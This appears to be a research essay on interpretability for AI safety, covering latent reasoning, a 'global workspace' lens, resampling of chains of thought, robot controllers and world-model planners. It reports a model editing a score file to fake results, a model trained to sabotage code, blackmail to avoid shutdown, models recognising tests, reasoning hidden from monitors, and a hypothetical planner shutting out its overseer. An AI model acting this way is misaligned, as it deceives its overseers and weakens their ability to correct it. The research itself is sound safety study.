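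A list of activations can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, although a network would use only a fraction of that. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut could use the extra capacity to consider several possible next steps at once. It got 97% of logic problems that required search right, compared with 78% for the same small model using a written chain of thought. It did worse than the written chain of thought on school mathematics, scoring 34% compared with 43%.

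In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that can repeat a block of its layers as often as needed before producing each token. The argument that hard reasoning must be written down assumes a fixed limit on steps per token, which this design removes.

Both models are far smaller than frontier systems. But if developers adopt either design at scale, there will be less text to read, and internal methods will be the main way to examine the reasoning directly. That would strengthen the case for interpretability but weaken the case for focusing it on language models, because a model that reasons in vectors is more like a network that never used words.

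### Thoughts a model could state but does not

Ordinary language models also do some reasoning without writing it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) examines the part of this reasoning that a model could put into words. A verbalizable representation is a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output a particular word, either now or later, though it may never do so.

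To find these patterns, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change to the activations *h* in layer *l*, at token *t*, would alter the activations in the final layer at that token and every later one. They then averaged the results over 1,000 varied prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying the activations from that layer by *J*ₗ, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list of words. The averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word by accident in any one prompt. A pattern that favours the same word across many contexts is one the model is generally ready to put into words.

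Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the tests of whether the model uses these patterns. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency, so several calculations must use the same pattern.

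The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that specialised brain processes share information through a small common channel. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic reports that the workspace can hold only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the workspace's contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

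The model can also keep these thoughts separate from what it writes. Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence while the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", so a monitor reading only the text would have seen no sign of the arithmetic.

The lens adds more to the text in some safety examples than in others. In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. The edit was already visible in the transcript, so the lens added only a possible motive. It added more with a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. This model's answers to ordinary requests looked unremarkable, but the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. The workspace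 also sometimes reveals that a model has recognised a test.

These results partly address the worry about unwritten thinking. Even when a language model writes nothing down, researchers can use its vocabulary to label some of its thoughts. A network that had never learned words would have no such labels, so language models are convenient to study, but there is little reason to expect the lens to work elsewhere.

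The lens still misses much of the model's processing. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Practised skills can also bypass the workspace. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that training had made automatic, such as describing some loan applicants more harshly, might not appear in the workspace either. A new plan to get past a reviewer probably would, since it needs flexible reasoning, but nobody has tested this on a plan that arose without deliberate training.

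### Following reasoning over thousands of tokens

A single run through a model's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Google DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledges that most interpretability methods address a single forward pass rather than long reasoning. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes, and the model usually picks each token partly at random, so fully explaining one pass may do little to explain why the whole chain reached its conclusion.

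Resampling methods work with the sentences instead. To test whether a sentence mattered, researchers return to the point just before it, have the model write something different, and let it continue to the end. They do this many times, both with the original sentence and with replacements, and compare how often the model reaches the same decision:

effect = P(decision | sentence kept) − P(decision | sentence replaced)

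Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues developed this approach in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They found that, on math problems, sentences in which the model planned or backtracked had an unusually large influence on the answer, while sentences in which it did a calculation had less.

A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), applied resampling to a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The models often wrote about self-preservation before resorting to blackmail. Replacing those sentences made little difference to how often they blackmailed, even though a reader would naturally take self-preservation as their motive. A model may return to an idea after researchers remove it, so the researchers kept resampling whenever the idea reappeared. Some planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

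The same work helps explain the undisclosed hints. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written with a hint, removed the hint, and had the model continue from various points in the reasoning. Although no sentence mentioned the hint, the reasoning still pushed the model towards the hinted answer, and this effect accumulated as the reasoning went on. A monitor that looks for an explicit mention of the hint would miss this, but comparing many samples can detect it.

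Resampling needs no access to activations, so its successes support the case for careful behavioural testing as much as the case for interpretability. It can show that a written reason did not drive a decision, but finding the unwritten cause still requires examining the model's internals. DeepMind's team and others therefore have reason to use resampling to find the few sentences where a decision changes, and internal methods to examine the forward passes that produced those sentences.

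The attack on Hugging Face would be a good case for trying this. Researchers could replace an agent's remark that its peers were already taking part, then see whether the agent still joined. They would need access to the research model, which OpenAI has restricted, and a copy of the agents' environment from that time. They would also need a large budget. If an agent had a million tokens left to write, testing one sentence from one of the about 700 agents would take 200 million tokens, for 100 continuations with the remark and 100 without it.

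## Robots whose controllers contain a language model

The argument for focusing on language models can still hold if other systems are dangerous, provided that a language model inside them does the planning. Robot controllers are the best place to check this condition, because most recent ones contain a language model. But they meet the condition only if the language model chooses what the robot does and the robot's movements depend on that choice. Otherwise, researchers could understand the language model thoroughly and still not know what the robot was about to do.

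### How a picture enters a language model

A robot controller takes in camera images the same way other multimodal models do. An image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network called an adapter converts these lists so that they can go in the same sequence as the words of the prompt.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which a picture becomes readable in the same terms as text. They connected the CLIP image encoder to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers, and trained only the adapter between them, a single linear transformation. The combined model answered questions about pictures roughly as well as an early system whose developers had also trained the language model. Because Gemma's weights never changed, it could represent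 a picture only with what it had learned from text.

This allowed the researchers to reuse sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma's activations for text. At each layer, they measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations at the 256 image positions and how many features it used. They also took the three most active features for each of 1,000 pictures, leaving out features that respond to almost anything, and GPT-4o judged whether the description of any of the three strongly matched something in the picture. All three measures settled around layer 18. In earlier layers, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations less accurately and used more features, and the top three less often included one that matched the picture.

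The visual information may well be present in the early layers, in a form that an autoencoder trained on text can't reconstruct. Developers also usually train the language model on images, which could make visual information readable in earlier layers, but Venhoff and colleagues left such models for future work. Their result still shows that researchers can use tools made for text to read some of what a language model takes from a picture, if they look in the right layers.

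### From camera image to movement

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf. A vision-language-action model repeats the following steps until the task is over:

1. Cameras on the arm and beside the table take pictures, and the image encoder turns each into lists of numbers.
2. The controller splits the instruction into tokens. Many designs also add the current positions of the robot's joints.
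3. The language-trained part processes the pictures and the instruction together.
4. The controller produces one or more actions. For a single arm, an action is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper.
5. The motors carry out the actions, and the cameras take new pictures.

Designs differ most in how they produce actions. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, outputs them as tokens. Its developers divided the range of each of the seven numbers that describe a movement into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, so the model generates a movement much as it would generate a seven-word sentence.

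Other controllers have a separate action expert, which turns the language-trained part's activations into continuous movements. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, the action expert has about 300 million weights and the language model about 2.6 billion. Developers train it by flow matching. They take a real sequence of actions *x*₁ from a human demonstration and mix it with random noise *x*₀:

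*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t x*₁

The expert learns to use *x*ₜ, *t* and the activations of the language-trained part to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. After training, it generates the next 50 actions together by starting with pure noise and refining it in ten small steps.

The experts also differ in how they get information from the language model. π0.5's expert can draw on the language model's activations at every layer. The expert in GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's controller for humanoid robots, has 32 layers, and only every fourth one receives information about the words of the instruction.

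A controller's design affects which interpretability tools work. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction captured at least 87% of the variation, but small errors were enough to make OpenVLA select the wrong action bin, and the robot failed every task unless the replacement was in the last layer. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that outputs continuous numbers, completed 80% of its tasks with an autoencoder in place, compared with 95% without one.

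### A slow planner and a fast controller

A large language model responds too slowly to steady a moving robot hand, so developers often split the controller into a slower part and a faster part. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 report on the first version of Gemini Robotics, the language-trained part runs on remote servers and a smaller action decoder runs on the robot. Actions arrive about a quarter of a second after the camera images they are based on. Each response contains several actions, so the robot can still receive 50 commands a second.

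Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind announced later that year, adds a separate planning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. If someone asks the robot to sort rubbish by the local recycling rules, the planner can look up the rules online and give the controller one step at a time in ordinary language. The controller can also write out its own reasoning before the robot moves.

π0.5 does both jobs in one network. It first writes a short subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and the action expert then produces about a second of movement. NVIDIA's 2025 report on GR00T N1, an ancestor of N1.7, describes a language-trained part that runs 10 times a second and an action module that produces movements at 120 a second. NVIDIA has also built a driving model, Alpamayo, that writes an explanation of the scene and its chosen manoeuvre along with a path for the car.

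These designs support the premise when a task takes several steps. A language model decides in words which object the robot should sort next, so researchers can study the decision with the methods they use on any other language model. The controller may need to do little planning. But supervising the planner gives someone control of the robot only if the controller follows the planner's instructions.

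### Slowing a robot arm from the inside

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether concepts in the language-trained part affect movement. They worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ

Each *w*ᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, and the activation of one neuron, *f*ᵢ(*x*), determines how much of that list to add. The lists have the same form as the network's final activations, so researchers can convert each one into scores for tokens. A list that gives high scores to "slow" and similar words is probably related to slowness.

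To see how robot training affects these concepts, the team compared π0, an earlier controller from Physical Intelligence, with the vision-language model it was built from. They sampled ten lists per layer and called a list interpretable if at least four of its 30 highest-scoring tokens followed a common pattern. The proportion of interpretable lists was nearly the same in both models. Training had switched fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions, although every layer had some. π0 had therefore kept most of the concepts, even though it outputs only movements.

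The team steered the model by picking 10 or 20 neurons that shared a theme and holding their activations at a fixed value. They tested this with OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Steering with "fast" neurons moved the hand 28% further on average than steering with "slow" ones, though the effect varied greatly between settings. Steering with "up" neurons had almost no effect in the early layers, but in the late layers it worked nearly as well as steering throughout the network.

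The team also tested a real UR5 arm, controlled by a version of π0 that outputs tokens. They fine-tuned the controller on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at different heights to a basket, and 120 of moving a toy seal at different speeds to a plate. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. Over ten runs for each setting, steering "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and steering "slow" neurons the slowest movements. Steering "high", "fast" or random neurons made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

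In the speed test, the team calculated the steered movements at each moment but had the arm carry out the unsteered ones, so it is unclear how a steered arm would behave over a whole task. Their main results are distances, heights and speeds, with no success rates to show whether steering made the robot worse at its job. The experiments are good evidence that concepts from language can affect how a robot moves, but they don't address how it chooses what to do.

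### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues examined that choice more directly, in more than 420,000 runs. They studied π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and two smaller controllers, X-VLA and SmolVLA, and used a sixth without language as a control. They recorded the activations *H* at each moment *t* while a robot performed task A. They then put the robot in front of a different scene, gave it the instruction for task B, and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones:

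*H*ₜ(B) ← *H*ₜ(A)

In π0.5, researchers intervened in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The robot followed task A's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs and completed task B in only 2.6%. Using random numbers of the same size also disrupted the robot, but didn't make it follow task A more often than chance.

The result held on a real UR10e arm. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded 76% of the time. When they told it to put a soft toy in a bowl while replaying activations from a run in which it stacked blocks, it reached for the blocks in all 26 runs. The reverse switch worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without the replay, the arm never switched tasks. When the team moved the object for task A 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place, the arm still reached for the old place in all 50 runs, and its gripper closed on air or on another block if one was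 there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert stores movements as paths to fixed coordinates. They think this explains why such controllers often fail when somebody moves an object, even if it's still in plain view. In one benchmark, changing objects' positions cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

The replay shows that activations near the output encode particular positions, but it doesn't show that the controller can't compute new ones. By the last two layers, the expert has already computed where to move, so replaying these activations is close to replaying the movements themselves. Without the replay, the same UR10e arm went to the object in its new place, so it must have used the cameras to find it.

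The replay also had different effects in the other controllers. Grant and colleagues report that X-VLA followed task A 99.8% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 96.4%, but these figures exclude moments when the movement resembled both tasks about equally. Including those moments lowers X-VLA's figure to about 50% and OpenVLA-OFT's to 77.9%. GR00T N1.5's figure is 57.0% or 6.7%, depending on the similarity measure.

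In SmolVLA, replaying activations in the action expert sent the arm along task A's path in 78.6% of runs. Replaying them in the language-trained part did so in only 25.6% and typically left the arm stalled. Grant and colleagues suggest using this difference to diagnose failures, with a confident reach to the wrong place pointing to the action expert and a failure to commit to any movement pointing to the language-trained part.

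To test whether the language-trained part selects the goal, researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. In a scene that allowed several tasks, π0.5 then completed the intended task in 12 of 150 runs, compared with 139 when it had the real instruction. Adding a single pattern of activations at the position of the missing instruction raised the number of successes from 12 to 113. A random pattern of the same size gave only 6 successes, and a pattern from another task gave 2. A similar edit raised GR00T N1.5 from 3 successes in 100 runs to 93, and edits also worked in SmolVLA and X-VLA. They did not work in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate expert for movement and handles the picture, instruction and movement in one stack of layers.

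These edits are the best evidence that robot controllers get their goals from a language model inside them, but the evidence is narrow. The pattern came from runs of the same task in the same scene, and no other instruction competed with it. Choosing a familiar task is also much simpler than making a plan.

### How far instructions govern movement

A controller that has learned which task goes with which scene may hardly need an instruction. LIBERO makes it possible to test this, because its groups of tasks differ in how much the scene gives away. In the "object" group, each of the ten tasks has its own scene, so a controller could recognise the task by sight. In the "goal" group, all ten tasks share one scene. Grant and colleagues compared success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one:

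| Controller | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | not reported | not reported |

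All the controllers in the goal comparison needed an instruction when the scene allowed more than one task. When the task was clear from the scene, OpenVLA-OFT barely needed an instruction, but SmolVLA always failed without one.

A controller can need an instruction without understanding it. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Changing the name of the object in the instruction made no detectable difference to where its hand ended up. Yet in every controller that used language, a probe could identify the type of instruction from late activations with over 99% accuracy. The information was present but had little effect on the movement. Probes have the same limitation in language models, where they can detect information that the model doesn't use.

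*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, from October 2026, looked for smaller effects inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction. The researchers then patched activations from the original instruction into the altered run, one layer at a time, to measure how much patching each layer changed the error in the predicted movement.

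Both experts reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more to a reversed direction. They reacted little to synonyms or more general words, as a good controller should. They also reacted little when the instruction named an absent object, which is more worrying, because a robot asked for a banana that isn't there shouldn't carry on as if it had been asked for the cup. The instruction had its strongest effect in the early layers of GR00T N1.7, and in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5.

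No robot acted on the altered instructions, so the study has no success rates. It also scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so an expert that correctly predicted a move to the right when the instruction changed from "left" to "right" would score as badly as one that predicted the wrong movement. The results show that words influence the predicted movement, but not that the controller interprets them correctly.

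The study also tested a shortcut for patching. Normal activation patching needs a new run for every layer. Attribution patching estimates the effects from slopes instead, using only three passes through the network:

effect ≈ (*a*(original) − *a*(altered)) · ∇*M*

where *M* is the error in the predicted movement and ∇*M* shows how it would respond to small changes in the activations. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates followed the results of full patching closely, with a correlation of 0.95. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.09. For reversed directions in π0.5, the shortcut even predicted a large effect of the wrong sign. Both experts learned by flow matching and take their information from a language model, so anyone who checked the shortcut only on GR00T N1.7 would have had good reason to trust it on π0.5.

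All these results come from controllers fine-tuned on small benchmarks with short instructions, and a controller with more varied training may depend more on language. Grant and colleagues found no change when they fine-tuned π0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations, but these were all of the same ten tasks. Physical Intelligence has since published π0.7, which it says has emergent capabilities. Grant and colleagues note that nobody has yet examined whether these capabilities come from combining skills in new ways or from memorising more movements.

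### When averaging loses the movement

An action expert that predicts 50 actions has a separate list of activations for each. Researchers who want a simple summary can average these lists before training a sparse autoencoder on them. Grant and colleagues tested what this does by running each controller on an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of its own activations:

| Controller | Success without an autoencoder | Each position kept separate | Positions averaged |
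|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging made π0.5 fail because it removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The failure would be easy to miss, since the averaged autoencoder still captured over 95% of the variation in its training data. An auditor who relied on that figure would think the autoencoder represented the controller accurately, although it had lost information the arm needed to work.

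*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites this as a finding across five controllers, but averaging was disastrous for only two of them in these tests. Even for OpenVLA-OFT, the damage depended on how the researchers put the result back into the model. In one comparison, success with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% when they kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's changes. They didn't report the same test for π0.5.

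Averaging can also be harmless for one purpose and damaging for another in the same controller. X-VLA moved better with averaged positions than with separate ones. But when the researchers used an autoencoder to restore a missing goal in X-VLA's language-trained part, the controller succeeded in 54 of 90 runs with separate positions and 2 with averaged ones. Researchers therefore need to test an autoencoder on the behaviour they care about.

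### Whether a robot's written reasoning moves it

Some controllers write a chain of thought before they act. Reading and correcting this text could be a convenient way to supervise the robot, but only if its movements depend on what the text says. For example, a person could read that the robot was about to pick up the wrong object and correct the text.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this with DeepThinkVLA, a controller with 2.9 billion weights that writes new reasoning before every ten actions. They used the LIBERO goal tasks, where the scene doesn't reveal what to do, and swapped the names of objects so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each of four conditions had 600 simulated runs:

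- In the normal condition, the instruction and the reasoning were both left intact.
- With a correct instruction but swapped names in the reasoning, success fell by 20.8 percentage points. In one run, the robot ignored the stove and lifted the cream cheese.
- With swapped names in the instruction, the robot wrote its own reasoning from the wrong instruction, and success fell by about 86 points.
- With the same wrong instruction but reasoning that the controller had written for the correct one, success rose again by 47.8 points.

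The third and fourth conditions differ only in the written reasoning, so the reasoning must have caused the recovery. But success remained 38 points below normal, while the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15, so the instruction must also affect movement without going through the written reasoning.

Controllers differ in how closely they follow their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which another controller, GraspVLA, received reasoning that didn't match its instruction. It followed the reasoning in 94% of trials and the instruction in none. They also point out that if a supervisor can correct a robot's behaviour by editing its reasoning, an attacker who can edit the same text can corrupt that behaviour.

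Written reasoning can improve a robot's actions without describing how the robot chose them. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. On 200 driving scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after a round of trial-and-error training. An annotator judged whether each version's explanation fitted the scene, and the researchers measured how far its planned path was from a human driver's.

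The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse, so training had evidently changed the driving in ways the explanations didn't reflect. This is only indirect evidence about what causes the driving, because a poor explanation can still influence a path. A more direct test would change one fact and check whether the action changes too. If Alpamayo changes lanes because of a fallen tree, as its explanation states, it should stay in its lane when researchers edit the tree out of the picture.

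Foutter and colleagues built such edited scenes to test a remedy. They trained a second network, Pinocchio, to score how well a model's description of the scene, reasons, chosen manoeuvre and path agreed. A driving model trained to earn high scores responded 1.6 times as well to rare edited scenes as a leading model. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still give a consistent explanation while choosing its path some other way.

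A robot can also try to follow its written plan and fail. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied CoT faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. A robot that writes "pick up the cup" and then knocks it over has this gap, even if the plan caused the movement. Anyone looking for deception would need to distinguish such execution errors from cases where the robot was not following its written plan.

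Trial-and-error training makes that distinction more important for the safety case. Training an action expert only to imitate human demonstrations does little to give it an aim of its own. Rewarding it for results could teach it behavior its overseers don't want, as happened when the simulated hand learned to block the camera's view, and that behavior could leave no trace in the language model. These experiments suggest that a monitor on the language-trained part might not detect an action expert that had learned to plan ways to get around people, though they give no evidence that any has.

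### What robot developers test for safety

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics describes several kinds of safety measures. Conventional controllers can handle physical dangers such as collisions, and Gemini's existing content policies cover what the model says. For dangers that can be recognized only by understanding the situation, the company helped create ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether actions are safe. Some questions come from real injury reports, and others pair an image with an instruction. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind released an improved version of ASIMOV and said the system could reason about safety before acting.

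These tests score a model's answers. A model might correctly answer that a robot shouldn't put a plastic bowl on a hot stove, and this would be useful in a planner that decides which steps to pass on. It would be weaker evidence of how a controller like π0.5 will behave, since π0.5 completed tasks after being told not to do them. A developer who wanted to rely on the planner's judgement would also have to show that a prohibition reaches the action expert and changes the movement.

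Interpretability could help with that, but the activation studies by Häon, Grant and their colleagues, and the October 2026 study, all came from universities working with openly available weights. Outsiders can't do the same with Gemini Robotics, because Google doesn't publish its weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team could give the planner an instruction it should refuse, pass the refusal to the controller in words, and patch activations to find out whether those words stop the arm.

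## World models that predict without words

Most recent robot controllers contain a language model that researchers can examine, even if its instructions don't always reach the arm. A robot can also work without one by predicting what each possible movement would lead to and choosing the one with the best result. For such a robot, the safety case has to show either that the system lacks safety-relevant cognition or that interpretability methods developed on language models also work on it. The first depends largely on how the system uses its predictions.

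### What people use world models for

A typical world model contains an encoder, which turns an observation such as a camera image into a list of numbers *z*, and a predictor *f*, which estimates how the list will change after an action *a*:

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Feeding each prediction back into the predictor gives a forecast several steps long. Developers use these forecasts in three ways:

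- They generate video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces a scene that a person can move around in, and the person chooses the actions.
- They train an agent inside the prediction. The agent practises in a predicted environment and then uses what it has learned in the real one.
- They choose actions by search. A planner tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

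A video generator doesn't pursue an outcome, so by itself it doesn't meet the definition of safety-relevant cognition. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) treats such generators as conceptually very different from the models that agents use for control. Trained agents and search planners do pursue outcomes, but a trained agent's goals are in a different place from a search planner's.

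### How V-JEPA 2 chooses a movement

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the clearest example of planning by search. The team trained an encoder with up to 1 billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the numbers the encoder would produce for the missing parts, rather than the pixels. The network could therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

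They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The training data did not include what task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded. The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls a robot arm as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into lists of numbers, *z* and *z*(goal).
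2. The planner draws many random action sequences.
3. The predictor estimates where each sequence would lead.
4. The planner keeps the sequences whose predicted ends lie closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
5. The arm carries out the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

The planner looks for the sequence of *n* actions that minimises

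‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ; *s*, *z*) − *z*(goal)‖₁

where *s* is the current position of the robot's hand and *P* is the predicted list after all *n* actions. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they had trained to imitate demonstrations. These are the average success rates, from ten trials of each task in each laboratory:

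| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, small gaps mean little, but most of the differences from Octo are large.

However, people did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. In a comparison with another world model, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead and still took 16 seconds to choose each action. At that speed, the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task take almost five minutes of computing. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number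 of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

### When the best-scoring plan is a mistake

A search planner can choose a dangerous action even if its goal is harmless and its search works perfectly. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, the positions in centimetres of a mug and a kettle along a 40-centimetre kitchen counter. The mug starts at 0, and the kettle, full of boiling water, is at 20. The goal picture shows the mug at 30 and the kettle still at 20, so *z*(goal) = (30, 20). The predictor has learned from videos with few collisions and wrongly predicts that the mug will pass through the kettle.

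| Plan | Predicted end | Predicted distance from goal | Actual end | Actual distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the mug over the kettle | (28, 20) | 2 | (28, 20) | 2 |
| Push the mug along the counter | (30, 20) | 0 | (30, 45) | 25 |
| Leave the mug alone | (0, 20) | 30 | (0, 20) | 30 |

The planner chooses to push the mug, and the kettle goes over the edge. The fault is in the predictor, which in V-JEPA 2-AC consists of 300 million learned weights. Someone checking the system could inspect the goal picture, the formula, and every candidate's score without finding it. Adding a penalty for moving the kettle wouldn't help, because the planner would calculate the penalty from the same wrong prediction and get zero.

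A supervisor also can't reliably check a planner's goal by looking at the goal picture. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports an attack on LeWorldModel, a small world model that plans towards a goal picture. A change to the picture too slight for a person to notice cut the planner's success on a task from 87% to 32%. A supervisor would have approved the altered picture, but the encoder turned it into different numbers, and the planner uses only those numbers.

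Real planners make errors like the one with the kettle. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested plans from three published world models by carrying them out after every round of the search. In one task, a simulated agent had to get through a door between two rooms. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. The search had found good plans and then replaced them with worse ones that the model predicted would end closer to the goal.

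This happens because the predicted score of a plan is its true score plus an error, so a planner that keeps the plans with the highest predicted scores also favors plans whose errors raise their scores. In the two-room task, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted score between two plans was real at round 10, but only 44% was at round 20. The problem wasn't visible in the predictor's own outputs. Its predicted scores distinguished failing plans from successful ones barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.51).

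Search often exploits a model's errors, but not always. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and search method that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. Planning again after each action can also recover much of the lost success. In the two-room task, stopping each search after ten rounds and allowing a second plan raised success to 88%. V-JEPA 2-AC, which was not one of the three models tested, used ten rounds in its timing comparison and plans again after every action, so the problem may be smaller there. However, a new plan can't reverse some mistakes, such as spilling boiling water.

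Tian and colleagues traced the two-room failures to faulty training data, in which the recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the pictures. When they corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose from 39% to 82%. Because better information fixed the problem, the failures count as mistakes of competence under the definition used so far, not as attempts to get around anyone.

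But better prediction could create a different danger. Suppose a cook always puts the mug back unless the robot first closes the kitchen door. A predictor that models the cook accurately will forecast the mug at (0, 20), a distance of 30 from the goal, if the door stays open, and at (30, 20), a distance of 0, if the robot closes it. The planner will therefore close the door and shut out the person who was correcting the robot, even though the goal picture shows only a mug and a kettle. This would meet all three parts of the definition: the system represents an outcome, represents an overseer, and makes a choice that depends on both.

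No experiment described here has found a world model doing this. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from clips of a few seconds showing an arm at a table, so it is far from predicting how a cook will respond. World models of this kind therefore seem to lack safety-relevant cognition because they predict people poorly or not at all, and nothing in their design guarantees that they will continue to lack it.

### Agents that learn inside a prediction

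The Dreamer agents, a series that began in 2019, practise inside a world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings. They first trained a world model to predict the game from video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then added parts that predict which action a player would take and how much reward each moment earns for a given task. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model and learned to choose actions that led to more predicted reward. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the real game.

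Such an agent's policy is the part that chooses its actions. In Dreamer 4, the policy outputs each action directly, so there is no list of rejected plans or picture of its goal to check. The developers give it a task, but training determines what it pursues when given that task. It may also have learned habits that exploit errors in the world model or in the predicted rewards, and these would remain after training.

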